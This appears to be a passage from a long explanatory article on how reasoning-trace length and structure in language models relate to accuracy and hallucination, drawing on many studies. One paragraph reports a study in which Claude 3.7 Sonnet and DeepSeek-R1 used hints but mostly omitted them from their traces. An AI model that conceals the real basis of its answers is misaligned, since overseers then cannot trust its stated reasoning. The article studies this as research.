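Here H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Measured in bits, D_l is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they share no tokens.

Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the last layer gives "79" a probability of 90% and "84" a probability of 10%. If layer 20 reverses these probabilities, D is about 0.53. If layer 31 gives "79" 60% and "84" 40%, D is about 0.09. The settling layer is the first at which D falls to 0.5 or below. This standard is loose, because a token can count as settled while the layer still ranks the wrong number first. For example, if layer 20 gave "84" a probability of 80%, D would be about 0.40. The settling layer stays the same even if D rises again in a later layer.

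A token is a deep-thinking token if it settles in roughly the last 15% of the layers. In a network with 36 layers, 0.85 × 36 is 30.6, which rounds up to 31, so the deep zone consists of layers 31 to 36. Here are ten tokens with invented settling layers:

| Token | 7 | × | 12 | is | 84 | , | minus | 5 | is | 79 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settling layer | 12 | 9 | 8 | 6 | **34** | 5 | 22 | 14 | 7 | **33** |

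Two of the ten tokens settle in the deep zone, so the deep-thinking ratio is 0.2. The pattern is invented, but the researchers found a similar one in a real response from GPT-OSS-120B, where words like "and" and "is" settled early and the results of calculations settled late.

If the model writes ten more tokens to restate its answer, and all of them settle early, the ratio drops to 0.1 even though the number of deep-thinking tokens is still two. All 20 tokens pass through all 36 layers, so the ratio measures how late predictions change, not how much computation the model does.

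In the researchers' example, GPT-OSS-120B wrote two responses to one AIME 2025 problem. The wrong one had 27,724 tokens, of which 13.9% were deep-thinking tokens, and the correct one had 3,725, of which 19.0% were. That is about 3,850 deep-thinking tokens in the wrong response and 710 in the correct one, so the correct response had a higher ratio but a much lower total.

Chen, Peng and colleagues also found that raising the effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B lowered the ratio while accuracy improved. They suggest that the model spreads its computation over more tokens at higher settings, and caution that the ratio may not be comparable between models or settings.

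### Five bins and the difficulty of the questions

The researchers tested the ratio on eight model variants: GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at three effort levels each, a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3-30B-Thinking. They used three mathematics contests (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025) and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For each variant and benchmark, they sampled 25 responses per question, sorted the responses into five equal bins by the measure being tested, and correlated the bins with their average accuracy.

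| Model and benchmark | Correlation of token count with accuracy | Correlation of deep-thinking ratio with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 32 combinations | −0.594 | 0.687 |
| GPT-OSS-120B medium, AIME 2025 | −0.365 | 0.862 |
| GPT-OSS-120B low, HMMT 2025 | 0.871 | 0.305 |
| GPT-OSS-20B medium, AIME 2024 | −0.827 | −0.192 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking, AIME 2024 | −0.869 | −0.657 |

The ratio correlated negatively with accuracy in only two of the 32 combinations, both on AIME 2024. Token count correlated positively in three, all with GPT-OSS-120B at low effort. The fairest baseline for the ratio is a preference for shorter responses, which reverses the sign of the token count and so has an average correlation of 0.594. The ratio's correlation was higher than this baseline's in 20 combinations and lower in 12.

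Correlations over five bins look much stronger than the same correlations over individual responses. If accuracy rises in even steps from 55% in the lowest bin to 65% in the highest, the correlation over the bins is 1, but the correlation between a response's bin and whether it is correct is only about 0.07. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports correlations of 0.197 to 0.367 with accuracy for TokenProbe, a different score that tends to be lower in responses with many low-confidence tokens. Those figures are probably closer to what to expect for individual responses.

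Each correlation also uses only five points, so as a rough guide it has to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. For the ratio, 12 of the 32 values do. The positive values in 30 of the 32 combinations are together better evidence than any one of them, even if the combinations share questions and models.

Question difficulty is a more serious problem, because each bin mixes responses to different questions. Suppose the model writes about 3,000 tokens on an easy question and is right 90% of the time, but writes about 15,000 on a hard one and is right 30% of the time. The bins of long responses then have low accuracy, even if length has no effect on accuracy for either question. Chen, Peng and colleagues describe no control for difficulty, so the mean of −0.594 doesn't show that writing more makes a model less accurate. Difficulty could also strengthen the ratio's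 association with accuracy if easier questions tend to have higher ratios.

Another of their experiments avoids the problem by comparing responses to the same question. They sampled 48 responses to each question, kept the half with the highest ratio and took the most common answer among those. They computed the ratio from only the first 50 tokens, so the full length of a response could not affect it. With GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort on AIME 2025, this method scored 94.7%. Voting scored 92.7% with all 48 responses, 87.3% with the shortest half and 86.7% with the longest half.

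The shortest and longest halves hardly differed in accuracy, which suggests that difficulty accounts for much of the negative correlation for this model and benchmark. The gap was larger for Qwen3-4B on HMMT, where the shortest half scored 63.3% and the longest 52.7%. Selecting responses by the ratio worked better than selecting them by length, but it beat voting with all 48 responses by less than one problem on a 30-problem test, and it didn't beat voting for GPT-OSS-120B on HMMT. Its clearest benefit was that it needed about half the tokens.

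### The shortest sufficient part of a trace

Researchers can also measure how much of the trace the model needs to answer correctly. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) split a trace at its line breaks into pieces u₁, …, u_N, then interrupted the model after each piece and made it answer. They defined a question's difficulty for that model as the smallest i for which u₁, …, u_i yields the correct answer. If the model is right without any trace, i is 0.

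In the 37-token trace about the pens, the number 79 appears at the end of the third sentence, after 20 tokens. A model that can't do the sum in one pass might need all 20, and the other 17 would be a check. A stronger model would need none of the 37, so the same text would have a sufficient length of 0.

The researchers applied this to models that answer questions about images and found that the shortest sufficient part was often empty. For ThinkLite-VL on the MMStar benchmark, traces averaged 10.9 pieces and the shortest sufficient parts averaged 3.6, even with unsolved questions counted at full length. They conclude that trace length is a poor proxy for difficulty. In some cases the model reached the correct answer and later changed it.

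Some of the early successes may be luck, because a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, and this method gives it another chance after every piece. To force the answer, the researchers also add the sentence "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem", which discourages the model from expressing doubt. The measure requires a known correct answer, so it can't be used to decide when a model should stop. It is also undefined for questions that have no answer, unless abstention counts as correct.

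Each forced answer can instead be compared with the model's own final answer, which doesn't require a known correct answer. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) does this for five models and finds that 41–52% of reasoning tokens come after the first match. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) adds a confidence threshold, so a weak guess that happens to match doesn't count. In principle, this approach also works when the final answer is "I don't know", as long as the text that forces an answer allows that response. But a match shows only that the model could already give its final answer at that point, and the tokens that follow may still be a useful check.

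### Labels for the steps

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, sorted the steps in reasoning traces into 17 categories in five groups: analysis, inference, judgment, suggestion and reflection. For example, deducing a result is inference, and "Wait, let me check" is reflection. They labeled 9,841 steps by hand and had a language model label another 267,693, mostly from DeepSeek-R1's solutions to mathematics problems.

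Agreement between the model and the human experts was 0.811 over all labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average across categories was only 0.594, because the model did worse on rare ones, including some kinds of reflection. The researchers treated each paragraph as a step, and splitting the text by sentence instead gave about 1.63 times as many units.

The labels reveal differences that a token count would miss, because two kinds of reflection can both add tokens but have very different effects. After reaching an answer, DeepSeek-R1 and another reasoning model, QwQ, often went on to check it. In DeepSeek-R1's traces, this checking corrected only five wrong answers, all of them formatting errors. In QwQ's, it corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. When the researchers instead prompted the models to work out why an attempt had failed and change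 their strategy, 43 of 62 such failures ended in a correct answer.

Chen, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that labels still describe the text, and the computation may be organized differently. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) compared the relations that readers find between steps with a measure of influence inside the model. Researchers get this measure by hiding an earlier step from the model and recording how much the probabilities of a later step change. The relations did not match the measured influence, so a sentence that begins with "therefore" may depend little on the sentence before it.

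### Whether the answer depends on the trace

Counting a trace's steps would be pointless if the answer didn't depend on the trace at all. One way to test for that dependence is to train models on the wrong traces. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes models trained on grade-school mathematics problems paired with traces from unrelated problems. They still correctly answered 82% of problems like those in training, but never wrote a valid trace. As in the maze experiment, a trace can look like a solution method without being one. But according to the paper, an invalid trace doesn't rule out useful reasoning inside the network, and the filler experiments are an example of such reasoning.

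Large reasoning models have learned from more sensible traces, so a better test for them is to edit a trace and let the model continue. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) did this with nine open models on problems they had all solved. They made seven kinds of edit at five points in the trace. The edits included a wrong step, a false fact and a paragraph from Wikipedia. The models usually still reached the correct answer.

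The continuations suggest that the trace still matters. The models often wrote "Wait", identified the inserted text as wrong or irrelevant, and went back to the problem. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models could sometimes answer correctly from a corrupted trace alone, with the question removed. So a model can use a trace and still answer correctly despite errors in it.

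Inserting the Wikipedia text made the traces of the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, 665% longer on average, not counting the insertion, and those of a 14-billion-parameter model 54% longer. Paraphrasing the first tenth of a trace without changing its meaning shortened traces by 59–61% in four of the five models for which von Recum and colleagues give this comparison. The paraphrase also lowered accuracy. It removed expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same more assertive style. Length therefore depends partly on the style of the text so far, even when the problem and the reasoning are the same.

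Other experiments damage or remove individual steps to find out which ones the answer needs:

- Chen, Wu and colleagues replaced steps with incompatible ones in traces for ten questions and let the model continue. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average necessity of a step was 0.41.
- *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) found that many steps had almost no effect on the answer, including some in which the model appeared to check its work.
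- *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) found that removing a step usually mattered for OpenAI's o4-mini, with a necessity of 74–88% on five of six tasks, and almost never for a reasoning version of Grok-4.

A step can have low necessity and still matter. If a model calculates 84 twice in a trace, removing either calculation changes nothing, although the model may need one of them. A step can also score high only because it states the answer. Garcia altered the last third of worked solutions before giving them to Qwen 2.5-3B. Accuracy fell by 76 percentage points when the solutions ended with a line stating the answer, and by 4 points when Garcia had removed that line but kept all the reasoning. The small model was mostly copying the stated answer. A model with 32 billion parameters showed almost none of this tendency. The experiment also tested how models read a finished trace,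 which may differ from how they use one while writing it.

*Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models became more accurate when they were given more of a reasoning trace, and that the gain came mainly from relevant content rather than from the added length or the style of reasoning.

A trace can also leave out something the answer depends on. In 2025 Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with hints, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored option A. When the models used a hint, Claude mentioned it in its trace 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. A count of steps would therefore leave out the hint in most cases, but include any reasons the model wrote for an answer it had taken from the hint.

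The traces that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, perhaps because justifying an answer takes more text than citing a professor. But models also mentioned hints less often on harder questions, which tend to have longer traces, so difficulty may account for some of the difference. Anthropic also notes that the questions were easy enough to answer without a trace, and that a model may find it harder to leave out its real reasons when it needs the trace to solve the problem. A count of steps is therefore probably most informative for problems the model can't solve in a single pass, such as long calculations.

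## Does reasoning longer make answers more accurate?

In many collections of reasoning traces, long traces end in wrong answers more often than short ones. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, lists several studies that found this. Hard questions produce both long traces and wrong answers, so the pattern could appear even if extra reasoning always helped. It therefore doesn't show that models would do better if they wrote less.

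### How difficulty can reverse a comparison

Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, and writes long traces mostly on the hard ones:

| | Short traces | Long traces |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 68 of 80 correct (85%) | 19 of 20 correct (95%) |
| Hard questions | 4 of 20 correct (20%) | 28 of 80 correct (35%) |
| All questions | 72 of 100 correct (72%) | 47 of 100 correct (47%) |

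In the table, long traces are more accurate than short ones on both easy and hard questions but less accurate overall, a pattern called Simpson's paradox. If the extra reasoning causes the gain within each group, making every trace long would give 130 correct answers out of 200 (65%), and making every trace short would give 105 (52.5%). The model in the table gets 119 right (59.5%), so someone who looked only at the bottom row and made every trace short would lower its accuracy by 7 percentage points.

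The same thing happens with real models. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) interrupted GPT-OSS-20B at set points on 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and made it choose an answer. If the model had already finished, they kept its answer.

| Tokens allowed | Accuracy on all questions | Questions still running | Accuracy on those still running |
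|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.4% | 100% | 43.4% |
| 512 | 64.1% | 40.0% | 35.5% |
| 2,048 | 71.1% | 10.0% | 24.0% |
| 8,192 | 72.9% | 0.4% | 0% |

Overall accuracy rises with the number of tokens, while accuracy on the questions still running falls because the model finishes the easier questions first. The fall in the last column is therefore not evidence that reasoning makes answers worse. The last row has only two questions still running. The second column stops at the model's usual length, so it can't show whether reasoning beyond that point would help.

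Comparing several traces for the same question removes the effect of difficulty. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) does this for a range of models. On mathematics benchmarks, the shortest trace for a question was more accurate than a randomly chosen one by 2.2 to 15.7 points on average. Across all benchmarks, the longest trace was less accurate than a random one by 5.4 to 18.8 points.

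Difficulty can't explain those gaps, but a bad start can still make a trace long and wrong. The result is a good reason to prefer the shortest of several finished traces, but a much weaker reason to shorten any particular trace.

### Comparing runs at the same point

Effort settings avoid the problem of bad starts, because the researcher chooses the setting before the model begins, but they raise a different problem. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 400 tokens at low effort and in 3,000 at high effort. The low-effort reasoning may have made more progress per token, or both runs may have had the answer after 400 tokens and the high-effort run continued anyway.

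Carlon and colleagues separated these possibilities by comparing paired runs of the same question after the same number of reasoning tokens. They used the 500 MMLU-Pro questions and the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, they let the model finish at low or medium effort, then cut its high-effort trace at the same length and recorded the answer it favored at that point.

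Finished low-effort traces were more accurate than high-effort traces cut to the same length in all eight comparisons, by 14.5 to 26.3 points. On MMLU-Pro, for instance, GPT-OSS-120B scored 75.5% at low effort, while its shortened high-effort traces scored 49.2%. This gap doesn't necessarily show that concise reasoning is better, because the high-effort traces were cut off where the low-effort traces ended and may have been in the middle of a calculation.

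The researchers therefore compared the runs at 512 tokens and sorted the pairs by which runs had finished. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-OSS-120B was 19.0 points more accurate at low effort than at high effort at that point. Pairs in which only the low-effort run had finished contributed 15.8 of those points, and pairs in which neither run had finished contributed the other 3.2. Across all eight comparisons, pairs in which neither run had finished contributed between −1.0 and +3.2 points, and their accuracy differences were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

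A shorter trace may show only that the model stopped sooner. Lower effort is the better choice under a tight deadline, but high effort can reach higher accuracy when the model has time to finish.

Prompts gave a similar result with Qwen3-14B. Telling the model that it had a limited number of tokens shortened its traces by 12–17%, but the size of the limit had little effect on their length. When the stated limit rose from 512 to 16,384 tokens, the median trace on GPQA Diamond grew only from about 3,740 tokens to 3,925. At matched horizons, the prompt changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +2.0 points, with no consistent direction.

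A different instruction, to reason very concisely and reach a usable answer quickly, did improve the early reasoning. It raised MMLU-Pro accuracy at 512 tokens from 59.7% to 63.5%. Among pairs in which neither run had finished, the gain was 2.7 points. At 2,048 tokens, the overall gain had shrunk to one point and was no longer clear.

Carlon and colleagues also recorded how much probability the models put on each option. When a finished low- or medium-effort trace led to a wrong answer, the correct option had a probability below 1 in 10,000 in 80–100% of cases. When a high-effort trace was cut off and led to a wrong answer, this happened in 0.3–25% of cases. Finishing a trace seems to make the model nearly certain of its answer, whether or not the answer is right, which would be a problem for any system that abstains when the model's confidence is low.

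### The inverted U

These comparisons leave open the possibility that too much reasoning lowers accuracy. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *When More is Less* that accuracy rises with the number of reasoning steps, peaks and then falls.

They tested this on a task where they could set the number of steps directly. They trained small GPT-2 models on sums such as 1+2+3+4+5+6+7, which contains six additions, using worked solutions of different lengths. A solution with one addition per step takes six steps, and a solution with three per step takes two. At test time, a special token specified how many additions to do in each step, so they could change the solution's length without changing the question.

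Accuracy rose and then fell as the number of reasoning steps increased. It peaked at more steps for longer sums and at fewer steps for networks with more layers. On sums with 24 additions, one model was right 96% of the time with 5 steps, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24.

Wu and colleagues explain the curve as a trade-off. Splitting a problem makes each step easier, but it also creates more steps that can go wrong. Let T be the number of additions, N the number of steps, M the model's capability (roughly, how many additions it can manage in one step), and C a constant for the largest problems its training covers. In each step, the model has to write down the right sub-problem, which fails with probability T/C, and then solve it, which fails with probability T/(NM). If every step must succeed, accuracy is

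A(N) = α · [(1 − T/C) · (1 − T/(NM))]^N

where α is a constant. Take T = 24, M = 48, C = 2,400 and α = 1:

| Steps | Additions per step | Chance that a step succeeds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 0.99 × 0.500 = 0.495 | 49.5% |
| 4 | 6 | 0.99 × 0.875 = 0.866 | 56.3% |
| 24 | 1 | 0.99 × 0.979 = 0.969 | 47.4% |

With 24 steps, each step is very likely to succeed, but 24 small risks add up to more than four larger ones. The best number of steps is

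N* = (T/M) · Z/(Z + 1), with Z = W₋₁(−(1 − T/C)/e)

W₋₁ is the lower branch of the Lambert W function, which solves w·e^w = x for w. In the example, N* is about 3.9. It falls to 1.9 if the model's capability M doubles, and rises to 5.7 if the sum is twice as long. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) makes the same prediction about capability using a different theory. It adds that AIME problems vary in difficulty, so no single length is best for all of them.

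The formula's main weakness is that it assumes one wrong step ruins the answer, with no chance to correct it. Reasoning models often go back over their work, and a check that catches an error makes the trace longer and the answer better. Wu and colleagues treat checking as another way to divide up a problem, but this ignores the difference between a step that must succeed and one that can correct an earlier mistake. If checks work well enough, accuracy need not fall as traces get longer.

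They also looked for the pattern in ordinary language models from the Qwen2.5 family, using hard competition problems. They sampled 60 solutions of varied length per question and found that the best length was 14 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 4 steps for the 72-billion-parameter model. For the larger model, solutions of the best length were up to 40 points more accurate than the longest ones. The true gap is probably smaller, because with 60 solutions spread over many lengths, luck partly determines which length scores best. The solutions were also far shorter than those of current reasoning models.

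### A peak in trained length

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, looked for a peak in accuracy among models trained to reason at different lengths. They used reinforcement learning to train three small models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters on mathematics, and one of them also on programming. Within each set of runs, they varied how strongly the training favored short responses and kept the data and the number of training steps the same.

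Accuracy often peaked at an intermediate response length. The clearest case was Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, where the best version scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per response, while the version trained without a length penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. For Qwen3-1.7B, though, the unpenalized version did as well as the best shortened one, or slightly better.

The researchers then sampled many answers to each question and looked at the most frequent one, called the mode. Mode accuracy is the share of questions on which the most frequent answer is correct. It kept rising with length, even where the accuracy of individual samples had leveled off or begun to fall. Here is an invented example with two questions and ten samples of each:

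| | Shorter-trained model | Longer-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 7 correct, 3 different wrong answers | 5 correct, 5 different wrong answers |
| Question 2 | 4 correct, 6 with the same wrong answer | 5 correct, 5 different wrong answers |
| Sample accuracy | 11 of 20 (55%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Mode accuracy | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Mode leakage | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The last row is the average share of samples that differ from the most frequent answer:

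Mode leakage = (1/|Q|) · Σ (1 − p_q)

where Q is the set of questions and p_q is the share of samples that give the most frequent answer to question q. In the real experiments, mode leakage rose with length among the longest-trained versions.

As accuracy declined, the most frequent answer got better and the individual samples scattered around it. This is roughly what error accumulation predicts, since random slips in a long trace lead to many different wrong answers. If long reasoning had led models to particular wrong answers, the most frequent answer would have gotten worse. The shorter-trained model may therefore be better for a user who takes one answer, and the longer-trained model for a user who samples many and takes a vote.

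Truncation might contribute to the scatter. Training capped responses at 16,000 tokens, and a model that averages more than 12,000 is likely to exceed that cap on some responses. If a similar cap applied in testing, responses cut off before giving an answer would lower sample accuracy without changing the most frequent answer.

### Reasoning past a correct answer

An average over many traces can't show whether a model reached the right answer and then changed it. Caldarella and colleagues interrupted image-reasoning models after each piece of a trace. They call it harmful overthinking when a model gives the correct answer at some interruption but its final answer is wrong, and verbose overthinking when it keeps the correct answer but goes on writing.

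ThinkLite-VL's accuracy on the MMStar benchmark was 65.6% with full reasoning traces. It would have been 76.7% if every trace had stopped at the first point where the model could answer correctly. The 11.1-point difference is, by definition, the rate of harmful overthinking. Achieving that gain would require the answer key to identify where to stop each trace.

Lucky guesses inflate the rate, but they are a poor explanation for the whole effect. If they were the main cause, the rate should be higher on multiple-choice questions than on questions with free-form answers. It was 11% on multiple-choice questions and 24% on free-form ones, though the two kinds may differ in other ways. Most of the errors in 4,842 harmful traces were faulty logic or misreadings of the image, and few were calculation mistakes.

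A model can have a high rate of harmful overthinking and still benefit greatly from reasoning, because the rate includes only the answers that reasoning spoils, not those it corrects. R1-VL, another of the models, scored 26.2% on the MathVerse benchmark with no reasoning trace and 52.8% with full traces. Stopping each trace at the first correct point would have given 68.5%. The model lost many correct answers by reasoning past that point, but it gained far more from reasoning than it lost.

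Carlon and colleagues directly tested how often further reasoning corrects a wrong answer. They took Qwen3-14B traces that had ended in a wrong answer, kept the first part of each, and had the model continue from there. When it had to answer immediately, it was right 20–30% of the time, depending on the benchmark and the length of the part they kept. With a long continuation, it was right 27–38% of the time. More reasoning helped somewhat, but the model returned to its original wrong answer in 36–56% of the continuations.

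### Tasks where more reasoning lowers accuracy

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks on which models do worse as they reason longer. In one, the model has to work out how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange. The answer is always two, but the prompt also contains irrelevant statements about probabilities.

The researchers controlled reasoning length by asking for more or less reasoning or changing the effort setting. They also studied natural variation in length by sampling five responses to each question and ranking them from shortest to longest. In both setups, Claude Opus 4 got nearly every counting question right with little or no reasoning, but only about 85–90% right with long traces. With five irrelevant statements in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest natural responses to 30% on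 its longest, but it did not drop like this when the researchers controlled the length.

Asking Claude Opus 4 for more reasoning lowered its accuracy. The DeepSeek-R1 results, however, are consistent with a simpler explanation, that the irrelevant statements sometimes distract the model and it writes more when distracted. Its long traces would then result from the distraction rather than cause the errors.

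In another task, models had to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study predicted the real grades best. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned longer, its predictions became less accurate because they depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predicted little. Giving the model a few examples of students with their grades, which it could check its ideas against, largely fixed the problem.

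Longer reasoning doesn't lower accuracy on every task. Gema and colleagues found no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks, and on a version of the counting task with irrelevant Python code, OpenAI's o3 became more accurate with more reasoning. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) used the natural version of the method on other benchmarks. Without distracting material, longer responses were more accurate on two benchmarks and less accurate on two others, but with it they were less accurate on all of them. As with DeepSeek-R1, that last comparison can't separate the effect of length from the effect of distraction.

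Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, found that o3's accuracy on the HiToM benchmark also fell, from 0.838 to 0.693, when they raised its effort setting from lowest to highest. HiToM tests theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. It uses stories in which some characters deceive others, and its hardest questions involve four levels of belief about belief. The setting made almost no difference on two other theory-of-mind benchmarks, ToMATO and ToMBench.

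Gong and colleagues attribute the drop to long deliberation on complex social problems. But part of it may come from their output limit, which they set at 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it. That is roughly 8,200 characters, at about four characters per token, and DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM cluster in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters. Many of those responses could have been cut off before giving an answer.

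The same explanation would fit Qwen3-8B, which scored 0.481 on HiToM with reasoning on and 0.706 when the researchers stopped its reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer. If the limit also applied to o3, the highest effort setting would have produced the most unfinished responses. Repeating the experiment with a much higher limit would show whether this explanation is correct.

### Tasks where current models gain

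Tests from 2026 include large gains from more reasoning as well as failures:

- *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) consists of tasks that people find simple, and its main score requires a model to succeed on four attempts out of four.
- *CaveBench* (2026) asks for the physical explanation of what images show, and compares two effort levels on the same 200 questions.
- *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) has 160 questions about the best explanation for some facts.
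- *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, cites DeepSeek's own results for one of its models on eight reasoning benchmarks.

| Test | Model | Lower effort | Higher effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Humanity's First Exam* | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 8.0% | 44.7% |
| *CaveBench* | Sol | 59.5% | 74.0% |
| *CaveBench* | Gemini | 15.5% | 8.0% |
| Best explanation, hardest third of questions | GPT-OSS-20B | 53.8% | 69.2% |
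| Average of eight benchmarks | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The largest gain was measured against no reasoning, because Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote no reasoning tokens at its minimal setting. Low effort produced 78% of the improvement. More effort mainly made the models succeed consistently on tasks they could already solve sometimes. This is the opposite of the scatter that Nohara and colleagues found when reasoning was very long, and it fits the rising side of an inverted U.

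The gain from longer reasoning also depends on how hard the questions are. GPT-OSS-20B gained 15 points on the third of the questions that people found hardest, but showed no clear gain on the easiest third, where it had little room to improve. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gained 9 points while using about 2.5 times as many output tokens.

In *CaveBench*, higher reasoning effort made Sol more accurate and Gemini less accurate on the same questions. Sol's accuracy rose from 40% to 100% on questions about driven pendulums but fell from 70% to 50% on questions about stress in transparent materials. Each of those figures comes from only ten questions, so the drop may be due to chance. *CaveBench* suggests that a model picks up more details from an image when it reasons longer, and that misreading some of them leads it to a wrong conclusion.

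*SciResearch-Eval* (2026) found a similar split between models in a test of scientific judgment with hypotheses fixed in advance. Claude 5.5 models improved steeply with more reasoning on its "physics-wrong" tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemma and Muse did not. In *TuringSpace* (2026), which uses interactive puzzles like those websites use to block bots, higher effort helped only some of the four models tested. Stronger models wrote more on the hard puzzles than on the easy ones, while weaker models wrote almost the same amount on both. The stronger models' reasoning was not longer overall.

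*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) tested eight models, partly on agentic tasks, and found that models often solved more tasks in total at higher effort but failed some they had solved at lower effort. Some of these reversals are bound to be due to chance. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task at either setting, it will succeed at low effort and fail at high effort a quarter of the time. The paper therefore does not claim that higher effort made those tasks harder.

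*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tests models on 85 visual questions that people answer far better than models do. More reasoning improved accuracy very little. Switching GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to its "xhigh" setting increased accuracy from 2.4% to 10.6%, or from two questions to nine, at nearly a hundred times the cost per question. Claude Fable 5 showed no gain at 31 times the cost. The paper concludes that the models fail to get the right evidence from the image, so they have nothing useful to reason about. Questions about facts a model never learned may pose the same problem.

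## Longer reasoning on factual questions the model may not know

A model can't work out a stranger's date of birth by reasoning, so it should abstain if it didn't learn the date in training. Longer reasoning might still help it recall a fact that doesn't come up at once, or recognize that it doesn't know the answer. It might also turn a weak guess into a confident wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues studied 14 reasoning models and found that accuracy mostly stayed flat as reasoning grew longer, while wrong answers often became more common.

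### The study of 14 models

The questions came from three sets:

- SimpleQA has short factual questions, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. The researchers used 800 of them.
- FACTS Parametric has questions like those people type into a search engine. They used 600.
- FRAMES has questions that combine several facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died. They used all 824.

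The models had no search tool. The prompt for 12 of them invited them to say "I don't know" when unsure. The prompts for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 didn't mention abstention, and Claude Sonnet 4's also told it to use its whole token budget. These two models' answer rates therefore aren't comparable with those of the other 12.

The researchers ran six models at two or three effort levels, from low to high. The two Gemini 2.5 models had budgets of 256 to 2,048 tokens, and Claude Sonnet 4 had 1,024 to 4,096. For the other five, the researchers used budget forcing, adding "Wait" up to 12 times. GPT-4o mini graded the responses, and human annotators disagreed with two of the 300 grades they checked.

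Extra reasoning added little accuracy. o4-mini used more than eight times as many tokens at high effort as at low, but its accuracy hardly changed on any of the three sets. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort and nothing more at high. The Gemini 2.5 models gained more than 6 points on SimpleQA as their budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but the smallest budgets often stopped them partway through their reasoning.

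Hallucination rates changed much more. These are some of the changes on SimpleQA:

| Model | Increase in reasoning | Change in hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | more than 8 times | +25 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 300 to 3,300 tokens | more than +15 points |
| o3-mini | more than 8 times | +12 points |
| GPT-5 | more than 8 times | +9 points |
| Grok-3 mini | low to high effort | −4.4 points |
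| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 530 to 1,580 tokens | more than −12 points |

The wording of the prompt can matter more than the length of the reasoning. At its normal trace length, Qwen3-8B answered 30% of SimpleQA questions incorrectly when the prompt invited it to abstain, and more than 90% without that invitation.

### The first few hundred tokens

All the comparisons in that table begin with a model that already reasons. Zhao and colleagues also compared some models with reasoning switched off, or at a minimal setting that produced no reasoning tokens, and with a small amount of reasoning. The abstention rates here are what remains after correct and incorrect answers on SimpleQA:

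| Model | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 20.1% | 24.5% | 55.4% |
| | 477 | 41.4% | 14.9% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0 | 15.0% | 82.4% | 2.6% |
| | 296 | 22.1% | 40.6% | 37.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 12.6% | 29.1% | 58.3% |
| | 192 | 22.4% | 48.1% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 3.8% | 77.1% | 19.1% |
| | 618 | 3.3% | 30.0% | 66.7% |

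A short reasoning trace doubled GPT-5's accuracy, so the model had learned many facts that it couldn't produce immediately. Qwen3-8B recalled no more facts, but it gave many fewer wrong answers.

Going from no reasoning to low effort, about 300 tokens, raised GPT-5 mini's abstention rate from 2.6% to 37.3%, without any instruction to abstain. Going from low to high effort added another 3,000 tokens and raised its hallucination rate by more than 15 points. Reasoning can therefore appear to make this model more or less cautious, depending on which effort levels a study compares.

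### Answer rate and error rate

A model can give more wrong answers because it answers more questions or because a larger share of its answers are wrong:

hallucination rate = answer rate × error rate among answers

The error rate among answers is 1 minus selective accuracy. Here is an invented example with 1,000 answerable questions:

| | Short traces | Long traces |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 300 | 320 |
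| Wrong | 200 | 390 |
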